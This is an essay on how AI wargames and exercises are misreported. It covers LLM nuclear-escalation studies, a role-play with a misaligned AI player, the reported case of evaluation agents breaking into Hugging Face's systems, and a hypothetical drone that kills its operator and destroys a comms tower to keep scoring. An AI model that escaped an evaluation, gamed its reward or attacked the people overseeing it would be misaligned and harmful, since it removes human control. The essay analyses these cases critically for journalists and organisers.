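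Further down, the post separates the exercise's premises from its results less clearly. It presents the players' uncertainty about who was behind the attacks as something RAND learned, although its account of the plot suggests that the designers had left the question open. That makes the uncertainty a premise, and only the players' reaction to it a result. The post then says of real cyber operations, "What once unfolded over years could soon happen in months." That may be true, but the exercise assumed this speed, so the evidence for it would have to come from tests of AI systems.

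### A game that "validates" a fear

The March 2025 Axios story about Intelligence Rising opens with the claim that the game validates alarm about runaway competition, and soon afterwards describes the cards, dice and teams. A game can validate that alarm only if it could also have undermined it, but this one makes its players rivals before play begins.

According to Axios, the creators say that results from the board game are "more instructive" than those from the online version. In support, Axios quotes one of the creators, Ross Gruetzemacher, as saying that games in person are "more engaging". Attentive players probably do produce better evidence than distracted ones, but people can still learn something false from an engaging game.

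Gruetzemacher also told Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". The first claim describes many games he has watched, while the second is his opinion of American politics in early 2025. That opinion may be well informed, but printing the two together makes it look like a result of the games. A reporter could have asked him which claim came from the games.

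The story's summary of "other key conclusions" has a similar problem. It states that issues such as misinformation and bias will emerge well before highly powerful AI, without mentioning players or a simulation. Both issues already existed, so this conclusion hardly required a wargame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a "scenario exploration exercise" in the abstract of their paper. The phrase is awkward for a newspaper, but a headline like "In a role-playing game about AI, players keep ending up in a race" would convey much the same thing.

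### When the source is a player

Reporters like first-person accounts because they come with scenes and a character. Adler published his in June 2025, and in its title he says that a crisis simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. He is the best authority on whether his own thinking changed. A story headed "Simulation shows how AI could take over" would use the same material to make a claim about AI instead.

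Adler says openly that the exercise used a borrowed forecast and dice, and he presents it as practice for rapid AI development "if it does happen". A press account that starts with his misaligned AI plotting against humanity leaves out the dice roll that made it misaligned.

Adler also warns that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up", which makes either outcome hard to interpret. If the humans win such a game, it may be because an ordinary person was playing the AI. If the AI wins, it may be because the facilitator allowed for this and let mediocre plans succeed. A reporter would have to ask how the facilitator ruled on the decisive moves, and players often do not know.

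About eleven other people took part, including players who represented the US President, his chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Some may have left with their views unchanged. Two or three short interviews would show whether Adler's reaction was typical, but even if everyone had reacted the same way, readers would learn only how people respond to the game.

### Rivera and the model that wanted to use its weapons

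When language models play, reporters also have to avoid confusing how certain models behaved in a game with how AI behaves in general. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and influential set of such games. In each game, the same model played eight fictional nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

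All five models escalated in some form, and "in rare cases" they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected their behaviour, so the results are not strong evidence of how AI decision-makers would act in general.

Discover magazine quoted the phrase about rare cases, but also told readers that AI systems "always escalate", whatever the scenario. Rivera and colleagues write that "most" of the models escalated within the period they studied. Discover added that AI systems seem more likely than humans to use nuclear weapons, although no humans played these games. Lamparth and colleagues provide better evidence for comparing models with humans. They put models and national security experts in the same US-China scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites their experiment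 in his own study of nuclear crises.

Discover's most memorable quotation, "We have it! Let's use it," was GPT-4-Base's justification for a nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes the model follow instructions and avoid harm, as Discover explained in a note. But Discover's conclusion was about "commercially available" models, and Rivera and colleagues had reported GPT-4-Base separately because they did not expect it to represent the models that companies deploy.

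### Payne's tournament

Two years later, Payne (2026) ran a similar experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

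Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. Nuclear signalling, such as an alert or a show of force, began at 125, the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. Strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

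The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The models could evidently follow the score, since one wrote that a lead of 3.98 put it "close to total victory". Accidents also raised between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions by one to three steps.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21. The exception must have been a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. In 76% of games, at least one side reached strategic threats. A player reached strategic nuclear war three times, apparently in two games. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

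The rate for individual players was lower than the rate for games, because a game counted if at least one side reached the tactical threshold. Claude reached it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model had 14 seats, counting a self-play game as two, so these percentages correspond to 12, 11 and 9 seats. The total is 32 of 42 seats, or about three quarters.

The share of decisions that were nuclear was lower still. Two players made about 650 choices in 329 turns. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions, apparently including mere signals, for which he could observe the opponent's next move. Last-turn choices had no next move, but even if all of them were nuclear, the total would be about 310, fewer than half.

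The definition of "use" may also be too broad. Any action numbered 450 or more counts as tactical use, which appears to include a threat at 850. In one game, Claude's explanation for such a threat was that it stayed below actual nuclear use. A player that jumped straight from conventional fighting to an 850 threat would count as having used a weapon it had only threatened to fire. Payne's published record of moves should show whether this affects the total.

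### How the 95% changed

Reports then used the same 95% figure to mean several different things. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives it three meanings. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* defines it precisely. Alaska Native News' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time During War Games* presents it as a rate over time. A summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), uses it to describe what the models chose.

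| Source | What it says happened in 95% of cases | Comparison with Payne's paper |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London, headline | AI chose nuclear signalling | Both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side did in all 21 |
| King's College London, first sentence | AI threatened nuclear strikes | Signalling also includes alerts and posturing |
| King's College London, quotation from Payne | Games saw tactical nuclear use | Matches |
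| Tom's Hardware | At least one model used a tactical weapon, in 20 of 21 matches | Matches |
| OECD | Models chose to deploy nuclear weapons | The counts can include accidents that no model chose |
| Alaska Native News, headline | AI opted for nuclear weapons "of the time" | Wrong unit, since fewer than half of all choices were nuclear |

"95% of the time" is the most misleading version, because readers will naturally think a model chose nuclear weapons in 19 of every 20 decisions. The article's first sentence changes the unit again, to 95% of the scenarios Payne designed. There were seven scenarios and 21 games. Saying that the models "recommended" nuclear weapons 95% of the time would add another error, because Payne had told them to play the leaders, not advisers. An adviser with the same information might behave differently.

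Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gets the main number nearly right and includes a helpful remark from Payne that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos. But Axios also reports that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, although GPT-5.2 reached that threshold in only 17% of its games without a deadline. Axios also reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time when an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the paper, they de-escalated 25% of the time after any nuclear-level action, and 18% of the time after actions at or above the tactical threshold.

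Some of the confusion began with Payne's paper. He writes in one place that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than signalling, and in another that tactical use occurred in 95% of games. Both statements are true if one counts players and the other counts games, but a reporter on a deadline may not work that out. Several footnotes also say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, while the main text explains that accidents caused it. Tom's Hardware's headline correctly mentions three strategic strikes, but a reader would not guess from it that two were accidents.

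Reporters might also misread the two studies as evidence that AI had become more warlike, since nuclear use was rare in the 2024 study and nearly universal in the 2026 one. The studies differed in other ways that could explain the gap. Rivera and colleagues used older models, eight countries and, in some games, no initial crisis. Payne put two nuclear powers into a confrontation that one of them had to win.

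### What made the models escalate?

Nobody yet knows how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the games. In September 2026, Dustin League and William Dawson described in War on the Rocks a small experiment in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. At first the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they held nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only after Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

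League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game cause the escalation. They contrast this with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory. They add that "just a few runs" of each version cannot settle the matter. If none of three runs of a version turned nuclear, the true rate could still be as high as 71%. A reporter would be equally wrong to write in a headline that their experiment had refuted Payne or that AI always chooses war.

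Payne's own results partly support each explanation. With no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached the tactical threshold and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won six of eight games. Its behavior therefore changed greatly with the situation, though Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios that contained them. The models also differed from one another within the same scenario. In one about defending an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 never passed 125 when playing itself.

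The script may also explain part of the models' apparent personalities. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But the instructions for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, dramatic and cunning, so a model that talked this way was partly following instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. That is a good answer to the claim that the script explains everything, but individual quotations still need a note saying which leader the model was playing.

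### Role-play, test or incident

Readers who see a story about an AI escaping control can no longer assume that the event was invented, as they usually could a few years ago. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. Stories about games now appear alongside stories about real break-ins, and often use the same verbs.

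A news story about AI escaping control has to say early on whether it describes a role-play, a simulated test or an incident. In a role-play, people respond to invented events, for example when officials advise a fictional president about an AI that has seized factories. In a simulated test, researchers put a real model in an artificial setting and record what it does. They might give it a mock company network, for example, and see whether it attacks computers it was told to leave alone. In an incident, an AI system affects real computers or people without authorisation, as when it enters another company's servers.

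The experiments by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues are simulated tests, even though the models were playing roles. Readers can't tell this from the word "wargame", so a reporter needs to say who or what was playing.

The Hugging Face case began as an evaluation and became an incident when the agents reached a real company's systems. The headline "AI hacks company in test" would suggest that the company was part of the test. It would be more accurate to write that the agents left the test and broke into an unrelated company.

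The difference also affects how people react. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum writer recalls finding written arguments about AI risk convincing for years, but feeling that the danger was real only after the Hugging Face incident. One person's account, from a forum where many people already worry about AI, is weak evidence about the public. But it fits the common-sense view that a real event should count for more than an imagined one. A story that presents a game as a real event can therefore lead readers to give the game more weight than it deserves.

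Databases can also make a simulation look like a real event. The OECD monitor lists Payne's tournament under a title about AI models that consistently escalate to nuclear war, although the models reached full-scale nuclear war only three times, apparently in two of his 21 games. The entry mentions simulated scenarios, and a monitor that covers hazards may have good reason to include a worrying test. But someone who counted entries to find out how often AI had caused trouble would be including a simulation. The page labels its summary as AI-generated, so a person may not have checked the wording.

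### What organisers can control

Organisers write the summaries and press releases that reporters read first. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect.

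News stories tended to exaggerate when the press releases did. When a release contained exaggerated advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. For exaggerated claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%. This does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and reporters may be inclined to exaggerate the same findings.

Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, later tested the connection more directly in a randomised trial of 312 press releases from British press offices. They randomly chose some releases to have their headlines and main claims revised to match the strength of the evidence. Among the resulting news headlines, 56% matched the evidence, compared with 52% for the other releases. The difference was small, but press offices did not always keep the changes, and some of the unchanged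 releases were already accurate. When the researchers compared releases by their actual wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release did, and 32% if it did not. This larger gap is less reliable, since careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. The trial found no sign that accurate releases received less coverage, which should reassure organisers who worry that caution will reduce their publicity.

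The wording of a headline can affect even people who read the whole article. Ecker and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people articles under headlines that either reflected the main point or emphasised a minor one. For example, a story about a long decline in burglaries could carry a headline about a slight rise in the latest year. Misleading headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred. A misleading headline about a wargame may therefore leave readers with the wrong impression even if the fourth paragraph accurately explains the role of dice and cards.

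None of these studies looked at wargames, and the first two mainly concerned health research, where the usual error is to confuse correlation with cause. Reporters who cover AI games more often mistake a game's premise for its result. Games may also reach the news by a different route. King's College London published its press release on 27 February 2026, a day after the Axios story and two days after the date of the OECD entry, so it cannot have shaped either. Axios instead quoted a blog post in which Payne had called nuclear use "near-universal". An organiser's first public post about a game is effectively its press release and deserves the same care.

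That post could state in its opening lines whether people or models played, what the designers fixed in advance, and what exactly any percentage counts. Payne's finding is newsworthy enough to survive such treatment. The Alaska Native News headline, with its closing attribution to a researcher, is 14 words long, and so is this corrected one:

> **AI models used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 war games that rewarded escalation**
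>
> Three AI models took turns playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a test by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. By his count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and no people played the same games for comparison. The test involved no real weapons or military systems and does not show how likely a nuclear war is.

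## When the public takes an exercise for a prediction, a plan or a real event

An accurate headline may not reach people who come across an exercise later, in a screenshot, a video clip or a forwarded summary. They may think that the events in the scenario really happened, or that the organisers were predicting or planning them. These mistakes need different answers. Someone who thinks the events happened needs to hear what actually took place, while someone who suspects a plot already knows that the exercise was fictional and wants to know why the organisers chose that scenario.

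### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's written account, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. In his description, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, whose refusals were getting in the way. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

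The story went viral once snippets of the society's account began circulating on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The Australian trade site Defence Connect ran it under the headline *Skynet goes rogue*, after the AI in the Terminator films. Full Fact's British fact-check, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), includes a tweet that people shared hundreds of times. The tweet's text did not mention a simulation, although the attached screenshot did, so someone who read only the text could have thought that a drone had attacked real people.

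Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Business Insider that the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal". On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

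"Anecdotal" was a poor word to use, because many people take an anecdote to be a true story. The complaint about context was not much better. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reproduces the society's original account, in which Hamilton says, "We were training it in simulation", so people who thought he was describing a simulation had understood him correctly. Stefanek's later wording, "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", was much clearer because it replaced the false account with a true one.

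Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right that a system rewarded only for hits would work around anyone who stopped it, but the story is not evidence for this. No experiment was run, and whoever made up the story chose both the scoring and the drone's response.

Some doubt remains about what the talk was based on. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or find out who had devised the thought experiment. The War Zone pointed out that press staff at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida. But the only known source for the story has withdrawn it, and nobody has produced other evidence that the test took place.

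Some corrections were easier to see than others. The War Zone's headline reports the retraction, but the article still opens with an officer's description of a simulated test before giving the update. Al Arabiya English's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) puts the denial first. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, examined an Instagram video that still presented the story as fact when it was posted on 2 June, the day of the society's notice.

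### Two pandemics on paper

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a three-and-a-half-hour exercise in New York about a fictional coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. The Center's *Event 201* lists 15 players from business, government and public health, an invited audience of nearly 130, and a public livestream.

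Three months later a real coronavirus was spreading in China. Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* describes widely shared stories claiming that health experts had predicted 65 million deaths from it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January 2020 in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*: "we explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". It added that the figures it had used to model the fictional virus did not resemble those for the real one.

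This reply was clear and specific, and Snopes quoted it. Nobody knows how many people saw the viral stories, or how many of those people later saw the reply.

The suspicion that the hosts had planned the pandemic also spread, and the statement did not address it. Denying foresight doesn't help with that suspicion, because a plotter would deny it too. It would have been more useful to point out that the organisers had streamed the exercise to the public, and that a coronavirus was an obvious choice for an exercise. British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016, in Exercise Alice, though their report was still secret.

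The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, gave a fuller answer when it had a similar problem. In March 2021 it held an online exercise with the Munich Security Conference for 19 senior leaders and experts. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, describe a scenario in which terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus in the fictional country of Brinia. The virus infects more than three billion people and kills 270 million over 18 months. In May 2022, close to the fictional outbreak's start date, real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries where the disease was unusual.

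In its published answers to questions, NTI called the timing "purely a coincidence". It said it had chosen monkeypox from several pathogens its advisers offered because it wanted one that differed from the Covid-19 virus. Monkeypox had been causing cases in Nigeria since 2017 and had appeared in Britain and the United States in 2021. By NTI's figures, the fictional strain killed about 9% of those infected, while the real strain had historically killed up to 1%. Readers could check most of this in other sources.

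The notice that NTI added to its older pages was less helpful. It appears above the report and the 2021 press release, and on the page for the launch event, NTI's *Report Launch*. It mentions social media posts about the matching dates and gives a link for anyone with questions. Readers who don't follow the link learn about the coincidence but not the explanation. Adding "The scenario was fictional, and we did not predict this outbreak" would have fixed that.

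A match between an exercise and a later real event is less surprising than it looks. If organisers run 20 exercises about plausible diseases, and each has an independent 5% chance of resembling a real outbreak within two years, the chance of at least one match is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). People notice the match and forget the other exercises. Similar coincidences are likely with AI wargames, because organisers often set their crises only a year or so ahead and choose dangers that specialists already worry about.

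### A test attack on the live display

The organisation that wrote an exercise can also mistake it for a real event. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning display of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command. The same information went to the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and to the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

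*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm for the President to read. According to Brown, officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them showed none, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. Officials ruled the attack false in under six minutes and did not raise the alert level of any nuclear forces.

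The check worked because the radars and satellites did not get their information from the test. Comparing screens could not have confirmed the attack, since all three command posts were seeing the same error.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the scenario came from software being used to test NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain why it had moved to the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact fault. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

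Attempts to reassure the public worried Moscow. Sources told The New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and was especially concerned that American leaders had apparently not been told. The National Security Archive considers the newspaper's information misleading, because the Archive dates a 3 a.m. call to Carter's national security adviser to that night, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to another false alarm, in June 1980.

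Later accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces were prepared, as well as about the call. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US military public affairs office, that commanders notified the President and prepared nuclear forces. Brown's memo contradicts the claim about nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his account deserves more weight.

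NORAD's remedy was to move software testing away from the live computers and into a new, separate facility that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

AI tools that summarise documents could cause an exercise to be mistaken for a real event. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a 2026 analysis in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case that begins with a fictional missile strike in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer then has three documents that agree with each other but are all based on one invented event.

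The analysis presents this chain as hypothetical and reports no case of it. It is plausible, though, because people leave things out when they shorten a text, and a label can look unnecessary. If each of three steps kept the label 95% of the time, about 14% of items would arrive without it. The invented strike might then enter a real assessment, and there may be no radar data to show that it didn't happen. A similar problem could arise in a ministry if a search tool retrieved a fictional intelligence report about a rogue AI from an AI wargame and listed it beside real reports.

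### How much a correction achieves

Corrections reduce false beliefs, but often not by much. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.35, where 0 means no effect. If you paired people who had seen a correction at random with people who had not, the person who had seen it would believe the false claim less in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% if corrections did nothing. For false claims already circulating in the real world, the effect was only 0.14, or about 58% of pairs. The drone story and the claims about Event 201 are of this kind.

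Corrections worked better when they gave people a coherent alternative explanation (average effect 0.55) than when they relied on the credibility of a source (0.14). This supports Stefanek's "thought experiment" wording over her assurance that the Air Force was committed to ethical AI. Rebuttals after the false claim also worked better (0.38) than warnings before it (0.16), so organisers need a correction ready as well as a label.

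Researchers disagree about how much of a false belief survives correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a small remaining effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a very large effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The two reviews selected different studies, so neither figure is a safe estimate for false beliefs about a wargame.

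Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay or after people had heard the claim several times, and better when they came from the source of the original claim. Hamilton was therefore the right person to retract the drone story, but about nine days passed between the conference and the society's notice. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more when people had thought of reasons to support them. This is a concern for AI wargames because players may spend hours working out how an AI could escape.

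Most of these experiments tested health claims, political claims or invented news reports. Researchers could test exercise material directly by showing people an unlabelled clip from an AI wargame, telling half of them that it came from an exercise, and asking everyone a week later what had happened.

### What to have ready

Organisers can prepare most of what they need before anyone misunderstands the exercise. Every page, slide and image should carry a label saying that the exercise is fictional, because people share them separately. Event 201 used prerecorded news broadcasts, and a few seconds of one can look real. A caption under a video disappears when someone copies the clip, so the words "fictional exercise" need to be in the picture itself throughout. This makes the game slightly less realistic, but the players already know it is a game.

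Software may drop a header when it summarises a text, so writers can also mark the fiction in the sentence itself: "In the exercise, AI agents shut down the port." The file's metadata should carry the label too, and a receiving system should not treat a report as verified if its origin is missing. An easy test, suggested in the Eurasia Review analysis, is to remove a label on purpose during an exercise and see whether any person or system stops the document.

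A short public statement should cover all three misunderstandings. For an invented game about an attack on a power grid, it might read:

> This exercise took place on 4 March. We invented the AI system, the company and the attack. Nobody tested a real AI system or touched a real power grid. We chose the grid because earlier public reports had described its weaknesses. We did not estimate how likely such an attack is, but we think grid operators need a way to work without their usual networks, for the reasons given on page 3.

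The statement also needs to name someone who knows the exercise and will take calls about it. The War Zone asked Hamilton's test wing about the drone but had received no reply by its 2 June update. A press officer who has to look for the facts loses the hours when a correction would help most.

Organisers should keep a dated copy of everything they release and mark any later changes to it. Johns Hopkins could say that it had always called Event 201 fictional, and sceptics can check this against a recording from October 2019. If the original isn't archived, a disclaimer added later can look like a cover-up. Withholding the report causes a similar problem, as the British government found with its pandemic exercises.

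### When a disclaimer hides the warning

Some people object that all these disclaimers lead the public to ignore exercises that contain a real warning. Event 201 partly supports this objection. On 17 January 2020, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations for dealing with a severe pandemic. The statement that the exercise was not a prediction followed a week later. Someone who saw only that statement could have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

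By early March, Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) was citing the same exercise to argue that the pandemic had been "utterly predictable". The two positions are compatible, because the organisers did not predict that virus or its death toll but did expect a pandemic of some kind. On their Event 201 page, they write that experts agree it is "only a matter of time" before an epidemic becomes global, which is a forecast without a date.

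A disclaimer should therefore be narrow. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A disclaimer such as "Nothing in this report is real" could likewise make readers doubt a sound recommendation. NTI avoided this when it denied having foreseen the monkeypox outbreak but said in the same answer that the world was "woefully unprepared" for future pandemics.

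That warning still needs evidence from outside the exercise. NTI could point to Covid-19, which had exposed many of the weaknesses its players discussed. Organisers of an AI wargame who want to warn about escaped AI systems can cite tests and incidents involving real systems, which readers can check even if they dismiss the game as fiction.
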